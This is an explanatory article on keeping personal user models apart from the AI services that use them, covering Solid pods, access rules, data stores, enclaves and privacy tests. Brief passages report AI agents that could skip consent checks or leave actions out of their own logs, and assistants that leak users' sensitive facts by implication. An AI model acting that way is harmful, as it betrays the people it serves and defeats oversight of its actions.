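# Keeping a person's data and preferences separate from the AI services that use them

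## What does it mean to separate the model of a person from the services that use it?

A user model is a representation of a person that a computer system uses to adapt to that person. It can contain facts, such as a home city, along with preferences, goals and guesses the system has made from the person's behaviour. News feeds, online shops and AI assistants with a memory all use such models. Usually the company that runs the service builds and keeps the model, and the person never sees it. The alternative is to keep the model with the person and let services use it only as far as that person permits.

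In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the usual arrangement a platform profile. They describe it as an "optimization artifact" that a company builds to improve matching, ranking, retention and conversion (the share of visitors who go on to buy). Much of the profile consists of embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program has learned from clicks and purchases. Nobody can read a preference from these numbers, and buttons such as "less of this" affect the profile only indirectly. Each service has its own profile of the same person, which covers only the behaviour that the company could observe.

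A user-held model is a user model controlled by the person it describes, or by someone bound to act for them. It can differ from a platform's profile in content as well as location. Liu and colleagues argue that a stable description of a person is too narrow, since someone may want efficiency on a business trip and beauty on holiday. They propose a "user-controlled intent layer" that also holds temporary goals, exclusions, trade-offs and limits on what an assistant may do. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and they acknowledge two limits. Platform profiles would continue to exist downstream of the new layer, and somebody would have to decide which entries are lasting, which inferences need consent, and what should happen when a person's stated wishes contradict their behaviour, all of which a company now decides out of the person's sight.

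### Three degrees of separation

Suppose a traveller wants a hotel in Lisbon for three nights. The traveller's own user model records that they have asthma and a budget of at most 150 euros a night. It also lists their past trips, with notes on how each one went.

With no separation, the booking service has no access to that model and works from its platform profile, which contains the traveller's searches, the bookings made on its own site and the pages the traveller lingered on. It can estimate a budget from past bookings, and it may guess that the traveller has asthma if they keep filtering for smoke-free rooms. The service ranks the hotels and the traveller picks one, probably from near the top.

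The weakest form of separation is a copy that the user can export. The traveller downloads a file from one service and uploads it to another so they don't have to start again. The new service then has the whole file, including the 150-euro ceiling, the asthma and every trip, and the old service still has its data. Liu and colleagues call this kind of portability shallow. Unless the person can also revoke access, disclose selectively, limit the purpose and audit the use, they write, a portable profile may reproduce the old asymmetry in a new form. For example, a service that knows the traveller's ceiling can leave out hotels they can't afford, but it can also rank a 149-euro room above an equally good one at 110.

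A further step is to keep the model in one store and have each service request access, which the store grants or refuses according to permissions the traveller has set. Solid, a set of web specifications for personal data stores, is one such design. For this booking, the traveller might share the price range and the need for a smoke-free room but withhold the trip history. The 2026 essay *Who Owns the Model of You?* describes a small prototype of this kind, Alma, in which a permission names a purpose and a scope and can carry an expiry time. The service receives a temporary "reading" that leaves out whatever the person has excluded. The essay's sample permission, for a coding assistant, lasts two hours and withholds health status and family details. A similar exclusion would have a drawback for the traveller, because a service with no record of the asthma cannot steer away from the room with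 the old carpet.

According to its developer, Alma can deny, filter, redact and log before it discloses data, but afterwards it can only refuse the next request. Each reading carries a "do not store" flag, but the flag is advisory, and Alma cannot stop the recipient from keeping the data, copying it or combining it with other records. The booking service can therefore keep what it has read indefinitely, along with everything it observes for itself, and it still ranks the hotels. The developer adds that there is no evidence yet that Alma makes AI agents more useful.

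The strongest form puts an agent, software that acts on the traveller's behalf, between the traveller and every service. The agent asks the booking service for all available rooms in Lisbon on certain dates, then filters out those that cost too much or would be bad for someone with asthma. The service receives the city, the dates and, when the agent makes a booking, the traveller's name and payment details. Over time it may infer more, such as a limit of 150 euros if the agent never books above that price. Still, the service no longer controls what the traveller sees, because the agent can reorder or ignore its ranking. But the agent has access to everything in the model, and it receives all the offers while the traveller sees perhaps three.

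Real systems can mix these arrangements. An agent may itself read from a store, for example, and a store may have an export button.

### Where the idea came from

Programmers first separated user models from applications for software engineering reasons. According to Kobsa's *Generic User Modeling Systems* (2001), the application did its own user modelling in the earliest adaptive systems, often with no clear boundary between that code and the rest. In 1986 Tim Finin published GUMS, a general-purpose component that accepted facts about a user from an application, checked them for consistency and answered the application's queries. Nobody ever connected GUMS to a working application, but later systems followed its pattern. By the late 1990s companies were selling user-modelling servers that let several applications share what they had recorded about a user. Keeping the data in one place also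 made it easier to protect and keep consistent.

The commercial servers that held user models belonged to the merchant, so the model was separate from the application but still inside the company. Kobsa lists among the advantages of these servers that they could combine customer data from across a business, such as purchase records and marketing research. Their models were also harder to read than those in the research systems of the early 1990s, one of which, Doppelgänger, let users inspect and edit their own models. Kobsa observes that commercial servers often went straight from observed actions to adaptations, without explicitly stating the interests or plans that might explain those actions. Kobsa also predicted "user model agents" that would stay with the user, perhaps on a chip in a wristwatch or a piece of jewellery, because mobile networks were too unreliable for a model on a distant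 server.

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, approached the subject from the perspective of the person being modelled. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines a reader, Jane, who wonders why her personalised newspaper offers her items about Flipper films. Jane should be able to open the model and find the cause, for instance that she had rated several such films highly, or had ordered some from a shop that passes its records on. Kay's strongest reason for this openness is that users should feel in control. She also provided a way to build such a model, the toolkit *um*, which stored the evidence for and against each entry, along with the source of each piece of evidence and the time it arrived.

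The later framework Personis took the model out of the application altogether. Its documentation includes the principle "I own my model". Applications can *tell* the model about new evidence or *ask* it for a value. When an application asks, a filter selects the evidence that application may use, and a function called a resolver turns that evidence into an answer. Services must therefore ask for a person's data, and Personis can refuse or give a less precise answer. The same evidence about location can produce "room 123" or only "at work", and a resolver for the traveller's budget could return "mid-range" without revealing the figure of 150.

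In March 2006 Doc Searls, a technology writer and editor, proposed in *The Intention Economy* that buyers should announce what they want and let sellers compete. He gives the example of a skier who is going to Park City and needs to rent a car. The skier tells all the car-rental companies at once the dates and the kind of vehicle, lists three loyalty-club memberships, and refuses to pay for insurance or for petrol in advance. That year Searls also founded ProjectVRM at Harvard University. VRM stands for vendor relationship management, the customer's counterpart to the software companies use to manage their customers. ProjectVRM's principles include that customers should be the point where their own data come together, and that they should be able to offer their own terms.

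Searls's skier discloses a good deal. Vendor relationship management is more about who starts the exchange and who sets its terms than about withholding information from sellers. One result is a technical standard from a working group that Searls chaired, which the engineering association IEEE (2026) published in January. Under the standard, a person selects one or more ready-made privacy agreements from a list that a neutral, non-commercial body maintains. The website, application or AI agent on the other side accepts one or declines, since the standard does not cover negotiation. If they agree, both sides keep matching records that either can later retrieve, audit or dispute.

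### Accountability, alignment and loyalty

A record that both sides keep is a step towards accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone is not enough, because information can be public without anyone in particular scrutinising it. Bovens also requires that a sanction be possible, even if no one imposes it, because without that possibility the actor is merely providing information.

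An AI service is accountable to a person if that person, or someone acting for them, can see what the service did, limit it, and penalise it for misconduct. Bovens treats accountability as looking back and counts a veto among the possible consequences. Limits are listed separately here because they are what a data store mostly provides, and it applies them in advance. The traveller can refuse to release the asthma record and can cut the service off after the booking. Seeing what the service did is harder, because a log at the store shows that the service read the price range on Tuesday morning but not whether it then raised its prices. Penalising the service is harder still, because a large company loses almost nothing when one traveller books elsewhere. A real penalty needs many customers acting together, or a regulator or court.

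Alignment is a different property, the degree to which a system's goals match the interests of the person it serves. A service can be aligned with someone who has no power over it, and a badly aligned service can still behave well to avoid the consequences of behaving badly.

Economists have long studied a version of this difficulty as the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose goals differ and who usually knows more about the work. The principal loses something because their goals differ, and also has to spend effort checking the agent's work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) treats the alignment of AI agents as a case of the same problem, and notes that controlling an agent closely defeats the purpose of delegating.

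Misalignment has at least two sources, and a user-held model affects them differently. One is ignorance. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a common failure, in which people leave something they care about out of a system's objective and the system's best solution pushes that thing to an extreme. An agent told to find the cheapest bed in Lisbon, with no record of the traveller's asthma, may well book a damp basement. A fuller model helps with that. The other source is a conflict of interest. If one hotel pays the booking service a higher commission, the service has a reason to rank that hotel first even if it knows about the asthma, and a fuller model may only help it sell the room.

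The law's traditional answer to conflicts of interest is fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest. Lawyers owe it to their clients and trustees to their beneficiaries, but shops do not ordinarily owe it to their customers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes loyalty as the agent putting the principal's interests ahead of its own. *Law Informs Code* (2022) applies the idea to AI, with care corresponding roughly to competence and loyalty to the faithful pursuit of human ends. It also argues that a detailed contract is no substitute, because even a complete one would leave one side with far more information and computing power than the other. Kolt reports that the leading American restatement of agency law currently treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a duty of loyalty would have to bind a person or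 company rather than the software itself.

Separation changes what a service knows, and an agent also changes who chooses among the service's offers, but neither need change the service's goal. Suppose a booking service ranks hotels by commission. If the traveller's agent rejects every room that is too expensive or bad for asthma, ranking by commission stops producing bookings, and the service has to find suitable rooms to earn anything. The service still aims to make money, and it behaves better only while the agent holding it to account stays competent and loyal. Liu and colleagues expect sponsorship and bidding for position to move to the assistant, which may show the user only one or two options. If hotels can pay the agent for one of those places, the traveller faces the same conflict of interest as before, but with an agent that has read the whole model of them.

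## How does a Solid pod control what a service sees?

Solid is the best-known design for keeping a person's data in one store and requiring services to request access. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, began it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the name is short for "social linked data". A pod is a space on a web server that holds one person's files. The person can get one from a pod provider or run a server themselves.

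In *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*, a July 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer write that under Solid a user's intentions are "reliably enforced across the entire ecosystem". The essay first appeared on the blog of Inrupt, the company Berners-Lee founded to build a business around Solid. How far the claim holds depends on what happens when the booking service requests data from the traveller's pod.

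### The parts of the system

The *Solid Protocol*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Solid Community Group, connects separate specifications for identity, login, storage and access. Each person has a WebID, a web address that identifies them. Opening the address returns a short profile, which can list the identity providers that can confirm who the person is. Organisations and programs can have WebIDs too.

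Login follows the Solid Project's *Solid-OIDC* (2021), which builds on OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. An identity provider checks who the traveller is and issues a signed token, so the booking service never handles the password. The token also identifies the app. In one Solid Project example, an app publishes a document with its name, logo and terms of service, and uses the document's address as its ID.

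A pod can hold any kind of file, but Solid favours linked data, which breaks information into three-part statements such as "this traveller / pays at most per night / 150 euros". Web addresses identify the parts, so two booking services that support the same vocabulary can interpret the statement the same way. Each document has its own address and is stored in a folder, which Solid calls a container.

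A pod server must support at least one of two languages for access rules. The older, the W3C Solid Community Group's *Web Access Control* (2022), uses a list attached to a document to set who may read it, write to it, add to it or change the list itself. A document without a list inherits one from its container. The newer, the same group's *Access Control Policy (ACP)*, has rules that can also match the app making the request and the identity provider that authenticated the user. ACP rules can deny access as well as allow it, and a denial overrides any permission.

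### One request from start to finish

Suppose the traveller keeps the budget and the health record in separate documents on a server that uses ACP. A rule on the budget allows reading when the person is the traveller, the app is the booking service and the identity provider is the one the traveller normally uses.

1. The traveller logs in to the booking site with a WebID, and the site sends the browser to the identity provider.
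2. The provider checks the password and issues a token to the booking service. The token names the traveller, the service and the provider. It works only with a cryptographic key that the service holds, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it.
3. The service asks the pod for the budget document and presents the token.
4. The pod checks the signature, then opens the traveller's profile to confirm that it lists this provider.
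5. The pod collects every rule that applies to the document, including rules passed down from its containers. It allows the read only if at least one matching rule permits it and no matching rule forbids it. The budget rule matches, so the pod returns the document with the figure of 150 euros.
6. The service asks for the health record with the same token. No matching rule permits this, and the pod refuses with the code 403, "forbidden". It can send 404, "not found", if the traveller would rather not reveal that a health record exists.

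A Solid pod controls access to whole documents. If the traveller had put the asthma in the same file as the budget, the service would have received both. Neither rule language can grant access to only part of a document, although Schneier and Ottenheimer include sharing "a specific field in a file" among the technologies that Solid brings together. To share fields separately, the traveller would have to put each one in its own document. A pod also doesn't turn 150 into "mid-range", as a resolver in Personis could, so someone has to write a second document with the vaguer answer and share that one.

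File names can leak information too. W3C's *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), a draft standard that grew out of Solid, permits a server to list documents in a folder even if the service can't open them, so a service that sees a file called "asthma-plan" could infer that the person may have asthma.

### Which app is asking?

The refusal in step 6 is fragile. The traveller needs to read their own health record, so the pod must have a rule that allows it. If that rule names only the traveller, it also matches the booking service's requests, because the service makes them under the traveller's identity.

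Forsyth and Horne describe the resulting attack in *Clark-Wilson Policies in ACP* (2024). An honest app saves a confidential document in the pod. The user then logs in to a second app, which an attacker has compromised, and an honest identity provider issues it a token. When the second app requests the document, the pod finds a rule that names the user but no app, and hands the document over. The user has only logged in to two apps with one identity, which is how people normally use Solid.

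Schneier and Ottenheimer give "Alice can read this document" as an example of the simple rules that a pod enforces. This rule lets every app that Alice logs in to read the document, which the owner probably did not intend.

Web Access Control rules can name users and groups, and the W3C vocabulary for access lists also lets them name the website an app runs from, in which case both the user and the site need permission. Forsyth and Horne's claim that the rules can name only users and groups is therefore slightly too strong. However, the browser reports the site, and a program running outside a browser can report any site. The W3C Solid Community Group notes that this field is not meant to identify apps. ACP's app IDs are better if the app has a permanent one. Many Solid apps receive a new random ID for each session, so no rule written in advance can name it. Forsyth and Horne would give such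 apps only data that any app could safely see.

The identity provider is another weak point. An attacker who takes over a provider listed in the traveller's profile can issue themselves a token in the traveller's name without the traveller logging in. An ACP rule can prevent this by accepting tokens only from named providers, as the budget rule does.

The traveller's pod is safe only if its rules specify the person, the app and the provider for every sensitive document. Forsyth and Horne think pod owners almost certainly lack the expertise to write such rules, and that most app developers may lack it too. They built a prototype security app that writes the rules for the owner. The app needs the right to change the rules on everything it manages, so its operator must be more trustworthy than any other app's operator. They suggest that the pod provider, which already stores the files, should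 run it. That may be the sensible choice, but it gives one intermediary both the traveller's data and the power to decide who gets them.

### What happens when the traveller withdraws permission

The traveller withdraws permission by deleting the rule. The next time the booking service requests the budget, the pod returns a 403 error. *How to Use Solid*, a guide aimed partly at people who let AI agents into their pods, calls revocation the most important capability Solid offers, because the user doesn't have to contact the developer or close an account. Under Web Access Control, containers can have separate access lists, and the traveller must then remove the agent from each one. The guide's claim that removing an agent cuts it off from every container at once is therefore not generally true.

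The service loses access to anything new. If the traveller's budget rises to 200 euros next year, the booking service won't learn it from the pod. The W3C draft also requires the server to stop sending updates about a document to a subscribed service once that service loses access. But, as with the Alma prototype, the booking service keeps what it has already read, including the old figure of 150 euros.

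The traveller may not know what the service read. Web Access Control encourages servers to keep records of activity on the access lists, but it doesn't require a log of who opened which document. If the health record had a faulty access rule for an hour, a server that meets the specification might be unable to show whether anyone opened the record because of it.

*How to Use Solid* proposes, as a partial remedy, that AI agents record each action in a pod folder before carrying it out. The folder's rules let an agent add entries but not change or remove them. The agent can still leave actions out, since it writes the entries itself. The guide's consent check has the same limitation. The agent's own code looks in the pod for permission before an action such as sending an email, and nothing in the pod stops an agent that skips this step.

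Temporary access works much like withdrawal. Schneier and Ottenheimer imagine a patient who gives a cardiologist access to heart records for a limited time. Neither of Solid's rule languages has a built-in time limit, though an ACP rule can require a digital credential, which can expire. The W3C draft adds start and end dates. In every version the limit applies only to reading, so a cardiologist who saves the records during the access period still has them after it ends. For insurance claims, Schneier and Ottenheimer rely on the law, expecting insurers not to keep information longer than privacy regulations make safe.

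### Rules about use

Usage control is meant to govern what a recipient does with data after receiving it. Its rules are usually written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018. ODRL can express permissions, prohibitions and duties in a form that software can read. For example, the traveller could set three conditions that an access rule can't express: the booking service may use the budget to rank hotels, may not pass the figure on, and must delete it within 30 days.

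The Linked Web Storage draft borrows from ODRL for its access requests and grants. A service submits a request that lists the documents it wants, what it wants to do with them and why. The person who controls the pod answers with a grant, which can be narrower than the request. In the draft's example, an agent asks to read and create files in a projects folder until a certain date, and the grant only lets it read them.

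A server that supports these grants must handle five kinds of condition: the app, the file format, the type of resource, the date and the purpose. It can check the first four itself, but it can only compare the purpose the service states with the purpose the grant permits. A booking service that states "hotel search" and then uses the budget to raise its prices will pass this check. The operations in the draft (read, modify, create and delete) all take place at the pod, so the draft uses ODRL mostly for more expressive access control and has no condition such as "delete within 30 days".

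Spadea, Carta and colleagues, in *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI* (2026), propose storing ODRL rules next to the data, so that an AI agent can take account of time limits and purposes while it works. An honest agent could then follow the traveller's wishes, which it might not otherwise know, but a dishonest one could ignore the rules, just as it could ignore Alma's "do not store" flag. To enforce a rule on someone else's computer, the traveller needs some control over that computer, which designs based on secure hardware try to provide.

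Still, an unenforceable rule can be useful as evidence. In the W3C draft, a grant records what the person authorised, for whom and on what conditions, but doesn't itself give access to the pod. If the booking service used the budget to set prices and someone discovered it, the traveller could use the grant to show a regulator the purpose the service had agreed to.

Schneier and Ottenheimer write that Solid "corrects the fundamental misalignment of incentives" on the modern web. A pod does not do this directly, because it leaves the service's own goal unchanged. It might help indirectly if competitors also read pods, because a traveller whose trip history is in a pod could then take it to one of them, and a service would have more to lose by treating people badly.

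### Generative AI over a pod

*Inference from Private Data* (Berners-Lee, 2023) argues that an AI assistant needs access to a person's private data to serve them well. This is easiest when one company supplies both the assistant and the email, as Google did when it let its chatbot Bard read Gmail, and Berners-Lee worries that this will strengthen monopolies. A pod offers a way round that, since any assistant can request access to it. Berners-Lee says Solid makes it easier to combine an assistant with private data, but that policy and law must supply protection the data architecture can't. The way pods work supports both claims. Inrupt has since developed the idea into an assistant called Charlie, and researchers have built their own prototypes.

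In *SocialGenPod*, Vizgirda, Zhao and Goel (2024) describe what they believe was the first working system to answer questions from documents in a Solid pod. Besides the pod, it has a web app that handles login and saves the chat history in the pod, a retrieval service that finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model that writes the answer. The user can replace any of these three parts and keep the chat history. In the main example, Alice lets Bob question an assistant about her project notes without giving him the full documents.

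The language model can't read the pod directly, but it receives the question and the documents that the retrieval service selects. In 2024 Vizgirda and colleagues judged that large models wouldn't run acceptably on ordinary devices, so the model usually runs on someone else's server. If the traveller asks which hotel would suit them, the asthma notes may go to the company that runs the model. The retrieval service receives more than the model does. Pod servers couldn't search documents by meaning, so the service copies the documents and searches them itself, and the user has to trust it with the copies. Vizgirda and colleagues suggest that pod providers could run these services, because users already trust them. They also warn that someone in Bob's position might extract the full notes by asking enough questions. Their paper is a demonstration and doesn't include measurements of any of this.

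Adi, Anggita and Kurniawan, in *Decentralized Generative AI Framework with Solid* (2025), ran some tests on their prototype, DIKE-Chat. It copies data from the pod into a cache, passes it to one of several language models and saves the conversation back to the pod. The user can change models during a conversation. At least one of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo, was available only as a hosted service, so the data had to leave the user's control to reach it.

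Adi and colleagues gave DIKE-Chat and five separate models the same pod data and five questions, then scored the answers by hand. DIKE-Chat averaged 4.8 out of 5 both for relevance and for avoiding invented facts. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 5.0 on both, and Qwen3, the weakest model, scored 4.4 and 3.2. In longer conversations, DIKE-Chat scored 21 out of 25 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 24. DIKE-Chat lost marks for coherence and style because its models write differently from one another.

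These scores provide little evidence about pods, because every model had the same data and the comparison therefore tests the effect of switching models. The questions were also general, such as one about the benefits and challenges of public transport in modern cities, and a model can answer them without knowing anything about the user. For privacy and control, Adi and colleagues judged that their own system met all twelve criteria, but they didn't measure what the model companies kept. They also report that users felt more in control than on centralised platforms, but don't give the ratings or the number of users.

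Spadea and colleagues deal with the problem more directly by running the language model on the user's own device. Software works out what a question is about and fetches only the relevant statements from the pod, so a question about money would bring up financial data but no health records. Because small models can handle only a limited amount of text, the software ranks the statements by how recent they are or how closely they match the question, and passes on the best. The user's reactions go back into the pod as new statements, so it gradually comes to hold a model of the user that contains inferences as well as facts.

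The evidence for this design comes from tests of its components. Spadea and colleagues predicted financial distress from a US survey using federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the raw data in one place. The federated model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 42.2%, close to the 42.4% of a centrally trained model and above the 33.3% average for models trained on single states. The gap between the federated and central models was wider on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, at 71.4% against 74.1%. They ran these tests before fully connecting the system to Solid, so it remains unknown how well a small local model would serve someone like the traveller from a real pod.

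### Who maintains Solid

The Solid Protocol is not a W3C standard, and its current editor's draft, version 0.12, states that it is not on the standards track. Of its two rule languages, Web Access Control has been a Community Group candidate text since 2022, and ACP is at draft version 0.9. Apps must support both, but a server can choose which to support. Inrupt's server uses ACP, and Forsyth and Horne demonstrated their attack on Web Access Control in the open-source Community Solid Server. The traveller's protection against the booking service can therefore depend on which software the pod provider uses.

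W3C's Linked Web Storage Working Group now handles formal standardisation. W3C published the group's first draft of the protocol on 31 March 2026, and the latest is dated 23 November. The draft keeps Solid's basic arrangement of documents, containers and outside identity providers, and accepts more kinds of login. Support for access requests and grants is optional, and much is still missing. The draft does not specify how a grant changes the rules that a server enforces, and its sections on the security and privacy of grants are still empty.

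The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, became the steward of Solid in October 2024. Its *Solid open call*, published in September 2026, offered six non-commercial projects six months of help from ODI engineers and a place to test their pods. The W3C Solid Community Group develops the older specifications. Inrupt sells server software, and Aaron Coburn, who works there, is an editor of the login specification.

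The W3C draft has a section on portability, meant to cover how people can change storage providers, but the group has left it blank. This gap affects the traveller's power over the pod provider. A traveller who is unhappy with the booking service can delete a rule, but leaving the pod provider requires moving the files and the rules, and possibly their identity as well. *How to Use Solid* describes a WebID as permanent and portable, but its sample WebID is an address on the provider's own domain. A traveller with such a WebID will need a new one after leaving, unless the old provider agrees to keep the address working. Every rule in other people's pods that names the old WebID will then no longer apply to them.

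## Can a service get an answer without getting the data?

A Solid pod shares whole documents, and a service can keep whatever it reads. Some designs avoid this by running the service's query where the data is stored and returning only the answer. For example, if the booking service finds forty hotels available in Lisbon on the traveller's dates, it could ask which ones suit the traveller and receive three names without seeing the budget or the health record.

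### Running the service's code beside the data

*openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) describes a personal data store for the records that phones and websites produce, such as locations, call logs and web searches. These records are hard to anonymise. In one dataset of people's movements, four approximate places and times could be enough to identify one person among millions. The store therefore uses a mechanism called SafeAnswers, which shares the result of a calculation on the records instead of an anonymised copy of them.

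One of their examples is a music service that chooses songs to suit the listener:

1. The service supplies a small program, called a module. Before installing it, the listener sees which data it will use and some examples of the answers it can send.
2. When the service needs the next song, it sends a request to the listener's store.
3. The module runs inside the store, in a sandbox that keeps it away from everything else. It reads only the kinds of data the listener approved, and picks a song.
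4. The store checks the answer and sends the service the name of the song.

Only the song's name leaves the store. The listener still has to trust the module and whoever hosts the store, which may be a company. A hotel module with access to the health record could signal asthma to the booking service by listing the three hotels in a particular order, and the answer would look harmless. The openPDS team left automatic checking of modules to future research.

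Two field studies used the store. The first followed people with post-traumatic stress disorder or depression, and a comparison group, through their phones for a month. Participants rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5 on average. The second, still running when the paper appeared, involved 70 young parents in Trento, Italy. The results concern people's willingness to use such a store, not whether a service works as well with answers as with raw data.

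De Montjoye and colleagues propose secure multi-party computation for questions about a group, such as how many of a company's customers are near a certain shop. The customers' data stores exchange masked messages, and the company learns only the total. *Libertas* (2023) brings this kind of calculation to Solid. In its example, workers find out their average pay before negotiating, without revealing their own pay to anyone.

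Databox applies the same idea to a small computer in the home. *Personal Data* (Haddadi, Howard and colleagues, 2015) proposed it, and the British research institute Horizon later worked with the BBC on the first working version. *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things* (Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, 2018) explains how it handles data from household devices. A company writes an app that runs on the box and comes with a manifest stating its purpose and the data it needs. The user can choose which devices the app reads and how often. The box enforces those choices and logs every query and export, so the user gets the record of access that Solid doesn't require.

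One of their apps calculates a score for a home insurance quote. It turns electricity readings into the probability that someone is at home at different times of day, then combines this with data from door sensors, the alarm and the user's location. The insurer receives only the score, and the user can inspect each step that led to it.

Horizon's *Databox* page says that with the box "data is never given away". That is true of the electricity readings, but the score the insurer receives is also information about the household. The insurer doesn't learn that the house is empty on weekday mornings, but it could still charge the household more for that reason.

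Haddadi and colleagues point out that local processing makes permission easier to withdraw. If the data never left the box, the user can remove the app and the company keeps only the answers it already received. But the user must trust the box, the software on it and its defences against repeated questions. Urquhart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with several apps on one box could combine their results into a detailed profile. They suggest software that checks for such combinations and warns the user.

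### Secure hardware and federated learning

A small computer at home can't run the largest AI models, and a company may not want to put its ranking software on a customer's machine. Secure hardware lets the calculation happen on someone else's computer. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a processor feature that seals off a running program and its data from the rest of the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), some enclaves let a person use an AI model without revealing the inputs or outputs to the system's operator. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running.

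Attestation offers a way to enforce the usage rules that a pod can only record. The traveller's store could check the attestation and release the 150-euro budget only to a program that ranks hotels, returns the list and erases the figure. But the booking service must agree to run such a program, and someone must have read its code, because an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless.

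Companies already sell this kind of protection for language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a model in an enclave and publishes a list of the model and instruction versions it has approved. Inrupt advertises enclaves for processing customers' data. These enclaves could also protect the notes that the Solid prototypes send to hosted language models.

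*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) puts a shared memory for several AI assistants inside enclaves. The cloud provider stores only encrypted data and can't see inside the software that extracts, searches and controls access to memories. In tests with 10,000 documents and 50,000 emails, this slowed the system by less than 20%. However, an assistant with permission still receives the memories it requests, and the prototype can also send text outside the enclave to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

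The user of an enclave must trust the chipmaker and whoever administers the machine. *EnclaveX* (2026) points out that in ordinary cloud set-ups an administrator can open a session inside the protected machine and read the data there. People with physical access to the machine are another risk. In 2025 researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use it to extract the keys behind Intel's and AMD's protections, including those that sign attestations. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, though the attacker must also take over the machine's operating system. The cloud company, which the enclave is supposed to exclude, could carry out this attack, although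 a stranger on the internet could not.

Federated learning is useful for finding patterns across many people. Each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, which a server combines. Spadea and colleagues used this method in their test on financial distress. The changes can reveal something about the data, so users must trust the server or rely on added noise or encryption, and they must also trust the training software on their devices. Whoever runs the training usually keeps the finished model and can apply it to anyone, including people who contributed no data.

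### How much detail does a good answer need?

A simpler method is to give the service a less detailed description of the person. Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, tested how much this costs in quality. Puda, short for Private User Dataset Agent, is software for collecting a person's browsing data and sharing it at one of three levels:

- **Browsing history:** the address, title and a summary of each page visited.
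- **Extracted keywords:** words taken from those pages, which can still include place names or medical conditions.
- **Preset categories:** entries from a fixed list of topics, with 26 broad headings, 256 narrower ones and 810 at the most specific level.

The list of categories limits what can leak by accident. A language model chooses the entries, but only from the list, so it can't include the name of a clinic. An entry can still be sensitive. If the list includes respiratory disease, choosing that entry for the traveller reveals nearly as much as the word "asthma".

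Eight people in Japan produced the browsing data by playing 20 fictional characters, such as an 18-year-old K-pop fan from Chiba. Each character had three browsing tasks of about half an hour. An AI travel planner then received the character's data at one of the levels, a budget and a trip length, and suggested three destinations with three sights at each. A second AI scored the plans out of 5 for how well they matched the character's tastes, whether they offered something new, and whether the reasons for them were valid.

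| What the planner received | Average score | Share of the gain over the profile alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 | – |
| Profile only (name, age, birth date, gender, address) | 3.30 | 0% |
| Profile and broad categories | 3.73 | 42% |
| Profile and narrower categories | 3.96 | 65% |
| Profile and most specific categories | 4.20 | 88% |
| Profile and keywords (best setting) | 4.27 | 95% |
| Profile and full history, with long summaries | 4.32 | 100% |

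Maeda and colleagues emphasise that the most specific categories kept 97.2% of the score for full history (4.20 against 4.32). The figure is correct, but it makes the categories look more useful than they are, since the profile alone kept 76% by the same calculation. The last column of the table instead compares each score with what the planner achieved from the profile. The most specific categories still do well, but the broad ones, which are the most private, lose more than half of the benefit of full history.

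Full history had its clearest advantage in the reasons for a plan, scoring 4.69 against 4.42 for the most specific categories. Keywords did slightly better than history for novelty, perhaps because it is harder to surprise people with plans based on every page they have read.

Several weaknesses limit how far these numbers can be trusted. Gemini 2.5 Flash both made the plans and judged them, so the scores may be biased towards its own style of plan. The judge also had the full browsing history, which if anything favours the plans made from that history. Its scores correlated only moderately with the average of eight human raters, at 0.45 to 0.53 depending on the criterion. The characters had spent only an hour or two reading about a few hobbies, and a short list of topics may summarise that better than it would summarise years of a real person's browsing.

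The test provides even less evidence about privacy. Every planner that received any data also received the character's name, birth date and home address, so none of the levels was anonymous. Maeda and colleagues ranked the levels by their design and didn't measure what a recipient could infer from each. They created the categories with GPT-5 nano, a cloud model that took in the detailed history and the keywords. A user of this prototype would therefore have to send OpenAI, which runs the model, the history that the categories are meant to protect. The team chose GPT-5 nano because the task was too large for many models that run on a user's own device, and expects that to change. They also designed a system for authorising services to receive data, but didn't build it.

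### What the answers give away

An answer can reveal more than it states. If the three hotels that suit the traveller are the only ones of the forty without carpets, the booking service can guess that carpets are the reason. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inference in messages that AI assistants wrote for their users. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes never mentions the illness but asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

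The test used ten invented people, ten sensitive facts (such as an illness, a religion or money trouble) and ten routine tasks. It included only combinations in which the task could be done without revealing the fact, and the assistants were told not to overshare. GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact, but in 25.2% of cases at least one of its five replies let another model guess the fact within three tries, after subtracting the correct guesses that model would have made anyway. The figures for Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash were about 16%. The assistant could have avoided some of these leaks, for example by asking whether the room had a fridge without mentioning medicine. A preference about carpets is harder to hide, because a useful answer has to leave out the unsuitable hotels.

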